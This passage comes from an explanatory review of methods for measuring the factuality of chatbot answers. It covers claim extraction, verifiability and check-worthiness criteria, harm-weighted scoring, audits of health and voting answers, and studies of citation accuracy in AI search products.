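I would trust the ranking more if someone else had written the labels. The Claimify paper uses its own definition of a factual claim and labels that its own team helped to write, so some of VeriScore's "misses" may be disagreements about what is worth extracting. It also tests on only one set of answers.

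### The FactBench criteria

In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 real user prompts that tend to produce false or inconclusive answers. *Think Through Uncertainty*, a 2026 training method, takes its wording test from their work and uses it to penalise a model for writing claims that nobody could check.

A claim must be objective as well as specific. Words such as "attractive", "suitable" and "significant" disqualify a claim unless it defines them in measurable terms, but a claim with a comparative such as "more viable" can pass if it implies a measurable trend.

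A forecast counts as checkable only if it states a condition, as in "if X happened, Y would follow", because a reader can then judge whether it is consistent and plausible. In one worked example, the claim that gold's price could drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared counts as checkable. That is generous, because nobody can observe a world without gold jewellery, and finding the claim plausible is very different from finding evidence for it. In another example, the claim that obese people without metabolic problems can be healthy is rejected because "healthy" is not defined, though a doctor could define it fairly easily.

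The borderline ibuprofen claims come out as follows:

- **(c) Many doctors prefer paracetamol.** As a factual claim about doctors' opinions, it passes on objectivity. The weak point is "many", which a lenient judge could treat as a measurable tendency and a strict one would reject.
- **(e) You should be fine for a day or two.** As written, this is a forecast with no condition. The rewritten version has one ("if they take ibuprofen"), which removes that objection, but "fine" is as undefined as "healthy", so the claim still fails.
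- **(f) It is the gentlest painkiller.** This fails because "gentlest" is an undefined evaluation. "Gentler on the stomach than aspirin" would have a much better chance, since it specifies the organ and the comparison.

The test therefore excludes (e), the claim the user is most likely to act on. A factuality score based on the remaining claims would be the same whether that reassurance was sound or reckless. Someone could rewrite (e) as a checkable claim about how often people on blood-pressure tablets are harmed by two days of ibuprofen, but that is not what the chatbot told this user.

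### Lost qualifiers and silent corrections

Splitting can also change a claim's meaning by removing a condition or modifier, a problem that *MedScore* (2025) describes in a study of medical answers. For example, a chatbot might write that people on blood-pressure tablets can take ibuprofen if their kidneys are healthy. Without the condition, the claim becomes that anyone on these tablets can take ibuprofen, and a checker may well refute something the chatbot never wrote.

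Some newer instructions are designed to prevent this. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), the prompt for splitting medical evidence includes dosages and if-then rules among the facts to extract and asks for a separate list of contraindications. Splitting can also work well on formal text. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 atomic facts from 20 sentences of medical conclusions, and the researchers judged the splitting reliable. But 20 sentences is a small sample, and chatbot advice to a worried patient is messier than formal medical conclusions.

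But if a claim keeps every qualifier, a single wrong date makes the whole claim unsupported. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) instead attaches the qualifiers to a core statement. The checker receives everything together but marks each part separately. For the ibuprofen study, the core is that a study measured the rise in blood pressure, and the qualifiers are the year and the number of patients. If the number of patients were wrong, the claim would lose one point out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, this method's scores differed from human annotators' scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on VeriScore's 9.0.

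A model that rewrites an answer into claims may also correct the answer's errors. If the answer gives a wrong date and the extractor writes the right one, the checker will support a claim that the chatbot never made. To prevent this, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to copy claims exactly, however implausible they look. The drawback is that the prompt also forbids the model to interpret anything, so it can't replace an unclear "it" with what the word refers to.

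### Vague, ambiguous and repeated claims

Even programs that filter for verifiability let vague claims through. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, scored about the same as or worse than a smaller model in the same family, although fewer of its claims were unsupported. This was because it often used words like "solid" and "well-known". For example, it called a guidebook "a solid foundation" for learning the Debian operating system, and the checker couldn't determine whether that was true. The smaller model called the book a guide to the basics, which the checker marked as supported. Two annotators reviewed 570 of these undecided claims from four models and judged 57% to be factual.

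A claim can also be vague because it leaves out information. Metropolitansky and Larson admit that Claimify may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California", since no word in it is ambiguous. But without a date, the claim is true of some periods and false of others. They decided against rejecting every undated claim because so much ordinary text has no dates.

Bullet points are a common source of ambiguity. For example, "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be a recommendation or a description of what a company has already done. The line introducing the list usually shows which is meant, but a program given only a few neighbouring sentences may miss it.

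Repeated and trivial claims distort scores more directly. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one remark about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Splitting the sentence about ibuprofen's date the same way would give "Ibuprofen is a drug", "Ibuprofen went on sale", "Ibuprofen went on sale in the UK" and "Ibuprofen went on sale in the UK in 1969". If the year is wrong, three of the four claims are still true, so the false sentence scores 75%.

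The number of claims extracted from an answer depends on the program as well as the text. From the same 200 GPT-4 answers, Liu and colleagues got 5,198 claims with a method called RefChecker and 10,686 with VeriScore. Their own method produced 10,032, or 15,216 when they counted each qualifier separately and kept duplicates. Some programs also limit the number of claims. The extractor in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* stops at four per sentence or ten per answer, whichever is lower, so a long answer may go largely unchecked. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instead uses a prompt with the instruction to "prefer recall over precision", meaning to include a doubtful claim rather than risk missing a good one.

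### Does better splitting lead to better checking?

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to extract claims in four steps within a single response. The model finds the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it to make sense on its own, notes relationships such as cause, time and negation, and then splits it into claims. They rewarded the model for lists of claims that led an automatic checker to the right verdict and that an LLM judge rated as well formed.

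The trained model wrote an average of 2.4 claims per sentence from PerplexityAI's biographies, while the 2023 FActScore instructions produced 10.8. The shorter lists led to better verdicts. Across six test sets, the checker averaged 71.8 with the trained model's claims, 69.8 with claims from VeriScore's instructions and 65.5 with claims from FActScore's. A perfect score is 100, and supported and unsupported texts count equally.

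When Magomere and colleagues removed the reward for well-formed claims and rewarded only correct formatting and correct verdicts, without first training the model on examples, the model learned to write fewer, broader claims. It improved on the kind of text it had trained on but got worse on another kind. Even the full method had a balanced accuracy of only 55.5% on long Copilot answers, where guessing would give 50%. A good list of claims is of limited use if the search finds the wrong evidence or the checker misreads it.

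Splitting may not help with short claims. Liu and colleagues gave a large Qwen model a set of claims together with the relevant evidence. It scored 86.2 when it checked each claim whole, 85.9 with their splitting method and 83.6 with VeriScore's. The gap was wider for a smaller Qwen model, which scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with the best splitting method.

One reason is that errors add up. If a claim counts as supported only when all its parts do, a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of true parts will wrongly reject about 14% of true claims with five parts (1 − 0.97⁵, assuming independent errors). The test also supplied the evidence, which favoured whole claims because splitting might have helped a checker search for it. Someone checking a long chatbot answer has to split it anyway to find out which part is wrong.

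### How far people agree on what is verifiable

Annotators agree fairly well once they have practised together. When Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators first labelled whether sentences contained a factual claim, their agreement was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters. After two practice rounds in which they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.72, and to 0.86 on the labels they felt confident about. The improvement suggests that "verifiable" is partly a convention people have to learn, and that a user reading an answer alone might classify some sentences differently.

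Magomere and colleagues had three co-authors judge whether each extracted claim was specific enough to check against a reliable reference. All three agreed on 81.9% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.7.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two annotators judge whether each of 4,467 pieces of text from chatbot answers was verifiable and self-contained. Both annotators said yes for 82.6% of the pieces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. These two figures imply that the annotators disagreed on about 10% of the pieces and both rejected only about 7%, so most of the pieces that at least one annotator rejected were accepted by the other. Easy claims account for most of the agreement, while most of the disputes are over claims like "Many doctors prefer paracetamol".

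People seem to agree more on what the claims are. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of conversations, annotators corrected lists of claims that a program had drafted. On average, 75% of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both, although starting from the same draft must have raised that figure.

The same annotators disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 26.4% of the chatbot's turns, mostly because they marked turns as unverifiable that were originally labeled verifiable. Of the 52 turns they newly marked as unverifiable, only 18 consisted mainly of opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The problem with the other 34 was that the evidence contradicted or failed to support their factual claims.

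## How many claims need checking, and how many are high-stakes

A list of checkable claims is usually too long to check in full, and some of the claims aren't worth checking. For example, "Cows drink water" is a factual claim that nobody needs to look up. Joko and colleagues call a claim check-worthy if it is worth checking and someone would need an outside source to do so. For their 2025 dataset, WildClaims, they counted such claims in real ChatGPT conversations. Between 18% and 76% of the conversations contained at least one, depending on the method.

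### Check-worthy claims in 3,000 ChatGPT conversations

The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of more than a million exchanges between ChatGPT and its users. Joko and colleagues kept the English ones, removed any about mathematics or coding, and picked 3,000 at random. These contain 7,587 ChatGPT answers, averaging 219 words each.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 extract claims from every answer twice, once with a simple prompt asking for facts that make sense on their own and once with VeriScore, the 2024 method that keeps only verifiable claims. Together the two methods produced 121,905 claims, though the same fact can appear in both lists. VeriScore's list was nearly three times as long as the simple prompt's, even though its instructions call for leaving more out.

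GPT-4.1 then labelled every claim as check-worthy or not under two sets of instructions, one much more lenient than the other. The lenient classifier flagged 91.3% of VeriScore's claims as check-worthy, and the strict one flagged 51.5%. Two of the researchers tested the classifiers by labelling 100 claims from each list by hand. Each claim in a batch came from a different conversation, and a third researcher settled disagreements.

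| | Simple prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Average claims per conversation | 10.4 | 30.3 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Hand-labelled claims that were check-worthy | 40% | 64% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, cautious estimate | 18% | 51% |
| Same, if both classifiers must flag the claim | 31.7% | 64.0% |
| Same, if either classifier can flag it | 41.3% | 76.4% |

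The cautious estimate multiplies the share of conversations that contain a claim by the share of hand-labelled claims that were check-worthy. This gives 45.1% × 40% = 18% for the simple prompt and 79.0% × 64% = 51% for VeriScore. The 76.4% figure instead counts the 2,291 conversations in which at least one classifier flagged a VeriScore claim.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from the extractors. The simple prompt extracted no claims from more than half of the conversations, so those conversations could not count as containing a check-worthy claim. With VeriScore, only 21% of conversations had no extracted claims.

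The cautious method also assumes that no conversation contains more than one claim, but VeriScore found an average of 38 in the conversations that had any. If a conversation had just two independent claims, each with a 64% chance of being check-worthy, the chance that at least one was check-worthy would be 87% (1 − 0.36²). Claims from the same conversation tend to be alike, so they aren't fully independent, but 51% is still probably well below the true share on VeriScore's list.

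The true share could be lower than the cautious VeriScore estimate, because a sample of 100 claims has a margin of error of about nine points either way. That would put the estimate anywhere from 43% to 58%.

The 76.4% figure has the opposite problem, because it barely separates conversations that need checking from those that merely contain claims. Only 79.0% of conversations contained any claims, and the classifiers found at least one check-worthy claim in about 97% of those.

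The number of claims to check matters more to a user than the share of conversations that contain any. The hand labels imply about 4 check-worthy claims per conversation with the simple prompt (10.4 × 40%) and about 19 with VeriScore (30.3 × 64%). The combined classifiers give 28 for VeriScore. The estimate of 19 may be too low because the hand-labelled sample took only one claim from each conversation, while long conversations supply much of the full list. The combined classifiers flagged 78 of the 100 sampled claims but 91.8% of VeriScore's full list, which suggests that the sample differs from the full list.

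By any of these counts, checking the claims takes a lot of work. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, so checking 19 claims would cost around $140.

### What the kappas imply

The combined classifiers agreed less with the final human labels than the two researchers had agreed with each other. On the simple prompt's claims, kappa was 0.504 for the classifiers and 0.672 for the researchers. On VeriScore's claims, it was 0.478 for the classifiers and 0.580 for the researchers. The strict classifier alone had a kappa of only 0.219 on VeriScore's claims.

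People judged 64 of VeriScore's 100 sampled claims check-worthy and the other 36 not. The published precision and recall imply that the combined classifiers caught 60 of the 64 but also wrongly flagged 18 of the 36. The strict classifier wrongly flagged only 9 but missed half of the check-worthy claims.

A false alarm rate of one in two greatly inflates the count of check-worthy conversations. Suppose a conversation contains five claims, none worth checking. If each has a 50% chance of a false alarm, there is a 97% chance that the classifiers flag at least one, and the whole conversation then counts as check-worthy. Joko and colleagues preferred the combined classifiers because they had the highest kappa on individual claims, but they may not be the best choice for counting conversations.

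The disagreement between the two people is harder to fix, because their definition doesn't specify who would check the claim or what would happen if it were wrong. A claim about a drug's side effects may be worth checking for a patient but not for a pharmacist who already knows the answer.

### Factual claims in stories and edited text

Users explicitly sought information in only 33.5% of their messages, while 18.8% asked for creative writing and 15.8% for editing. Yet the combined classifiers found at least one check-worthy claim in 57.7% of the creative-writing answers when the claims came from VeriScore, and in 41.3% when they came from the simple prompt.

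Creative writing can contain factual claims because many stories take place in the real world. One user asked how fourteenth-century English knights and Japanese samurai would have dealt with each other. ChatGPT's answer described the samurai's "Bushido code" as part of the period, which is a checkable claim about history. Another user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, and ChatGPT cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. A third user asked for a better freelance profile, and ChatGPT's rewrite included claims about what certain sales software can do.

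The 57.7% looks high, given that Song and colleagues found only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's fiction. At that rate, an answer of about a dozen sentences would contain less than half a claim on average. The difference is probably due partly to the category including "what if" questions about real history, and partly to the classifiers' false positives.

These figures describe older versions of ChatGPT, and current models may make more or fewer claims per answer. They also cover only English conversations. The filter for mathematics and coding removed about a fifth of those conversations, so the results don't show how often programmers get wrong claims about software libraries.

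### Check-worthy and high-stakes are different labels

A high-stakes claim is one that could cause serious harm if it is wrong and someone acts on it. Whether a claim is high-stakes has little to do with whether it is check-worthy, as two claims from the ibuprofen answer show.

A check-worthiness classifier would probably flag claim (d), that ibuprofen went on sale in the UK in 1969, because most people would need an outside source to confirm it. But if the real year were 1971, the error wouldn't affect a user's decision about whether to take a tablet.

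An extractor would probably discard claim (e), "You should be fine for a day or two", before it reached the classifier, but if the claim is wrong for this user, it could lead to kidney damage. Chatbots do make this kind of mistake. *eClinicalMedicine*'s editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a study of four major chatbots where some answers suggested that heartburn was likely harmless without considering the patient's history.

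Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, rate checkability and potential harm separately. They had language models write 5,880 misleading news articles, and an LLM judge rated each from 1 to 5 on several scales. The checkability scale runs from pure opinion or rhetoric (1) to text full of statements that evidence could refute (5). The harm scale runs from no plausible harm (1) to severe, large-scale or irreversible harm (5). A third scale measures the effort of checking, from one claim that someone could debunk within a minute to several claims that require experts and may never be settled.

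The scales are meant for whole articles, but they work well enough for the two ibuprofen claims. Claim (d) would score high on checkability and 1 on harm, while claim (e) would score low on checkability and much higher on harm.

Harmfulness and checkability do not always rise together. Huang and colleagues compared seven ways of prompting a model to invent an article, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The method that produced the most harmful articles on average scored 59.8 for harmfulness and 87.8 for checkability, while the method that produced the least harmful scored 44.2 and 96.1.

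### Ways of assigning stakes

The easiest way to assign stakes is by topic, treating everything about health, law, money or voting as high-stakes, because nobody has to read the individual claims. But this method would give ibuprofen's launch date the same label as the reassurance about taking it, and it would miss the invented Ontario law if a program had classified that conversation as creative writing.

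A more precise method is to ask how much harm a particular claim would do if it were wrong. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) did this for veterinary answers. Six language models answered 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service, and the researchers split a sample of the text into 4,068 claims. For each claim, three raters, including at least one practising vet, rated the harm that would result if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). They ignored whether the claim was true. In a separate task, they judged whether the quoted sources supported it.

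The raters agreed less on harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467) than on whether the sources supported a claim (0.623). In a statistical model of the ratings, the raters appeared to be fairly consistent but to use the scale differently, with some giving higher scores throughout. The ranking of claims by harm is therefore more reliable than any count of claims above a cut-off such as 4.

VetScore combines the two ratings by giving each claim a weight:

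weight = (harm rating)^2.426

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. Suppose a sentence gives a drug dose, rated 5, and the year of a study, rated 1. The sentence scores 98% if the sources support only the dose, and 2% if they support only the year. Without weighting, it would score 50% in both cases.

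The weights made less difference on real answers. One LLM judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored each answer by the fraction of its possible harm that the sources covered. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' combined scores, compared with 0.81 when harm was ignored. The harm ratings did help in measuring total unsupported harm, raising the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. That total is more useful for deciding which passages a person should look at first.

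*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a similar error score for legal answers, with a weight for the risk that each claim poses to the user:

error = (total weight of the faulty claims) / (total weight of all claims)

A claim is faulty if it is unsupported, too broad or outside the scope of the question. Averaging can hide one dangerous claim among many safe ones, so a separate measure in the same proposal includes a veto on answers that present an unsafe, unsupported claim as settled.

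The stakes also depend on whether the harm can be undone. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a polling station, the voter may have to make a second trip. If it gives a registration deadline that is a week too late, the voter may lose the chance to vote in that election. VEX-Bench's harm scale doesn't rate reversibility separately from severity.

None of these ratings captures how likely the user is to act. VetScore's raters had to assume that a vet would act on every claim, including ones that most vets would skim past. A fuller estimate would multiply three quantities:

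expected harm = chance that the claim is wrong × chance that the user acts on it × harm if they do

For the ibuprofen answer, the second quantity is close to zero for the launch date and high for "You should be fine".

Niwa and colleagues' importance labels are a rough guide to what users will act on. Their annotators marked 25.2% of claims as directly answering the question, 65.3% as related information and 9.4% as irrelevant. Among claims that the evidence settled, about 22% of both the direct answers and the related information were wrong. The researchers also tested six language models as fact-checkers. All six were less accurate on the direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

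An important claim is not always a high-stakes one. Asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, a chatbot in the study wrongly answered that there is normally a fee, and somebody who believed that might hesitate to call. The study also asked whether a vegan meal on a Japan Airlines flight really consisted of one banana, and a wrong answer to that would do little harm. A side detail can also matter more than the direct answer. The ambulance answer included the number to call, 119, and a wrong number could be more dangerous than a wrong fee.

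Rejecting a true claim can cause harm too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that flatter or agree with their users, gives each claim one label for the harm if the user is wrong and the model agrees, and another for the harm if the user is right and the model objects. It also labels each claim's validity, with categories such as valid, contested and unverifiable, so it covers both checkability and stakes. But the claims come from users, not chatbots.

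The same idea applies to chatbot answers. If the user wrongly believes "You should be fine", the harm could be serious, but if they wrongly doubt it, they only spend a few minutes calling a pharmacist. When a chatbot correctly warns someone to stop taking a dangerous combination of drugs, doubting the answer is riskier than believing it.

### What topic shares can and can't show

No published study seems to give the share of a general chatbot's claims that are high-stakes. VetScore has harm ratings for thousands of individual claims, but they come from clinical questions about animals, where we would expect a high share. An LLM could quickly apply the same scale to ordinary conversations, but it might overestimate the share. Kartáč and colleagues found that the models' most common rating was 4, while the experts mostly used 2 to 4.

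The available figures count conversations or users by topic, not claims. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), Anthropic said that about 0.51% of a sample of consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involved elections or voting. The editorial in *eClinicalMedicine* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week who use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice.

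To get from topics to stakes, somebody would also need to know how many claims in each topic are high-stakes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of a chatbot's claims are about health, that 30% of those are high-stakes, and that 1% of all other claims are. The overall share would be:

5% × 30% + 95% × 1% = 1.5% + 0.95% = 2.45%

Nearly two fifths of the high-stakes claims in this example are unrelated to health. Using the 5% share alone would give twice the true figure and would often pick out the wrong claims.

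Topic shares help show how many people could be affected. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a week, half a percent would mean about 500,000 conversations about elections. Because even a small share can involve that many conversations, there is good reason to test the answers on those topics directly.

### An audit of health answers

An audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI in February 2025. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 responses. Two experts on each subject rated the responses. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method in its news report *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

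The experts considered 49.6% of the responses problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. Of the 49 highly problematic responses, 40 were answers to open-ended questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They rarely added caveats and refused to answer only twice.

BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), covers questions that the researchers wrote to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, though its headline makes them sound neutral. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have exaggerated the problem. The results show how these chatbots handled leading questions on subjects where misinformation is common, and ordinary health questions could get better answers. The models are also nearly two years old, so the 49.6% shouldn't be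 read as an error rate for current ones.

The figure is also a share of answers, not of claims. If an answer contains ten claims and each has a 7% chance of a serious fault, about 52% of answers will contain at least one fault (1 − 0.93¹⁰, if the faults are independent). A chatbot could therefore give faulty answers half the time even if most of its claims were sound. The experts' ratings can't be converted into a rate per claim, though, because an answer could also be problematic for what it left out.

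### An audit of voting answers

The second audit took place before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test seven chatbots and AI search tools, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) is the nonprofit's own account of the results.

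In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote contained a fact that was wrong or out of date. In a separate count, 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. If all the misleading answers were also inaccurate, about two in five inaccurate answers could have led someone to lose their vote. This audit is one of the few that separate errors with consequences from other errors, but it counts whole answers rather than individual claims.

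The rate varied widely between products. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have missed the deadline.

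McQue (2026) reported the findings and the companies' replies for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. That would matter because most voters use the website or the app. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

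Timing could have affected Claude's results too. In mid-October, EconoTimes reported that Claude would start answering questions about polling places and voter identification later that month, so some answers in the October sample may predate the change.

The error rate also depends on whether researchers count omissions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), an article in *Time*, describes a different study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or out of date. For example, an answer can give the correct registration deadline but omit that the voter has to bring identification.

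NPR also ran its own test, in which four out of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed. Such recommendations are neither true nor false, so they would not add to any of these error rates, even if a voter used the list to vote.

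## Whether citations make an answer checkable

When a chatbot gives a registration deadline with a link to the election office's website, a voter can open the page and look for the date. Without the link, the voter has to find the right page first. A citation (a link or reference attached to a statement) lets the reader check whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether it is reliable. An answer can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

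### Links to pages that don't exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. If a page didn't load, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had no archived copy. The researchers concluded that the model had probably invented the links with no archived copy.

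A reader can still use a dead link if the archive has a copy of the page. The archive had copies for about two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, but for none of those from GPT-4.1. The researchers call their figures for invented links a lower bound, but the figures could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for testing its own links, the share of dead ones fell from 4.9% to 0.8%, and two other models improved even more. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. It tests only whether a page loads, so it can't catch a working link that leads to a page about something else.

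### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation support is whether a cited page backs the sentence that cites it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured it in two ways:

- citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that make a claim about the world
- citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

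Here is an invented answer of five sentences about ibuprofen, with six cited pages.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. | Page 1 confirms this. Page 2 is only about paracetamol. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It can irritate the stomach and harm the kidneys. | Page 3 covers the stomach and page 4 the kidneys. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
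| A 2019 study of 4,200 patients measured the rise. | Page 5 describes a 2019 study of 2,400 patients. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Many doctors prefer paracetamol. | No citation | No | None |
| Ibuprofen went on sale in the UK in 1969. | Page 6 gives this date. | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Pages 3 and 4 each support only half of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it. Page 5 also supports part of its sentence, but it doesn't count because no citation supports the number of patients.

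A chatbot could raise its recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence, but most of the pages would be irrelevant, which would lower its precision. Citing a source only for its safest sentence could raise precision but would lower recall.

Neither measure tests whether a sentence is true, so the sentence about doctors lowers recall even if most doctors do prefer paracetamol. The measures also don't account for whether a claim is worth checking. Liu, Zhang and Liang wanted a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

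"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports a study from early 2023 in which people rated answers from four AI search engines to 1,450 queries. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The search engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, although four products are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers suggest that copying closely from a page makes a citation accurate but can fill the answer with irrelevant text.

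### True claims with useless citations, and false claims with faithful ones

If the sentence about 1969 linked to a leaflet on ibuprofen doses, the date could still be right, but the reader would have to find another source to check it.

A false claim can also have a citation that supports it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes a test by the podcast host Thomas Germain. He published a blog post saying he had won a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship, which he had made up. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and mentioned his victory. A reader who traced the claim to his post would have found that the post supported it.

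In another case from the same article, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as a member, so anyone who opened the link could have caught the error.

Sometimes the cited pages only raise doubts about a claim. An AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The Overview cited a Facebook page that had no date, a travel blog that was imprecise, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A careful reader would have learned that the date was uncertain, but would have needed another source to settle it.

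A link exposes an error only if the page is more accurate than the answer and the reader opens it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Wrong and unsupported answers in Google's AI Overviews

The AI startup Oumi counted wrong answers and unsupported claims separately. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how the company searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each AI Overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited text supported each claim. For the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in early 2026, the results were:

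- 9% gave a wrong answer.
- 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim.
- 39% gave the right answer and had support for every claim.

The unsupported claim in any of the 52% could be a true side detail, since Oumi tested only the answer to the question for accuracy. Even in the incorrect overviews, the cited text supported about half of the claims.

In Webb's account, the share of all 158 overviews in the comparison that were correct but had incomplete support rose from 37% to 56% after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The Star reported these figures as shares of the correct answers only, but those shares are about 42% and 60%. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94% even as the citations became less complete, though 158 is a small sample.

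Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect real searches. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores differ by at most about 3 percentage points between SimpleQA and Google's own corrected version, which answers the complaint about mistakes but not the one about real searches. A bigger problem is that Oumi compared claims only with the passages the links pointed to, so a claim counted as unsupported even if the next paragraph on the same page supported it.

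Xu and colleagues checked claims in AI Overviews against the full text of the cited pages. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, 7,583 of which produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into claims, compared 98,020 of them with the cited pages, and classified 11.0% as unsupported: 7.0% were missing from every cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the pages conflicted.

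Oumi's equivalent figure was 33%. The two studies used different questions, evidence and verifiers (the models or people who judge support), so their results can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. But the share of fully supported overviews was similar, at 42% for Xu and colleagues and at least 39% for Oumi. Xu and colleagues' overviews contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's, so they had many more chances to include an unsupported one.

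Even 11.0% may be too high, because the researchers couldn't read most social media and video pages. They estimate that the rate could fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Health overviews did best, with 94.8% of claims supported, but the sample included only 74 of them, all on trending searches.

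### Long reports with long lists of sources

A deep research report can contain more than a hundred statements and dozens of links. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search and research products in August 2025 with 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in various fields.

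For each answer, the researchers made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it, as judged by an LLM. Citation accuracy, which is much like citation precision, is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. In their example, four of the seven citations are accurate (57%), and the answer cites four of the ten supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 40%. When thoroughness is low, the reader may have to search the list of sources for the page that supports a statement.

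The table covers six of the products. A statement is "unsupported" if no listed source supports it, and the figure includes only statements relevant to the question.

| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
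| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

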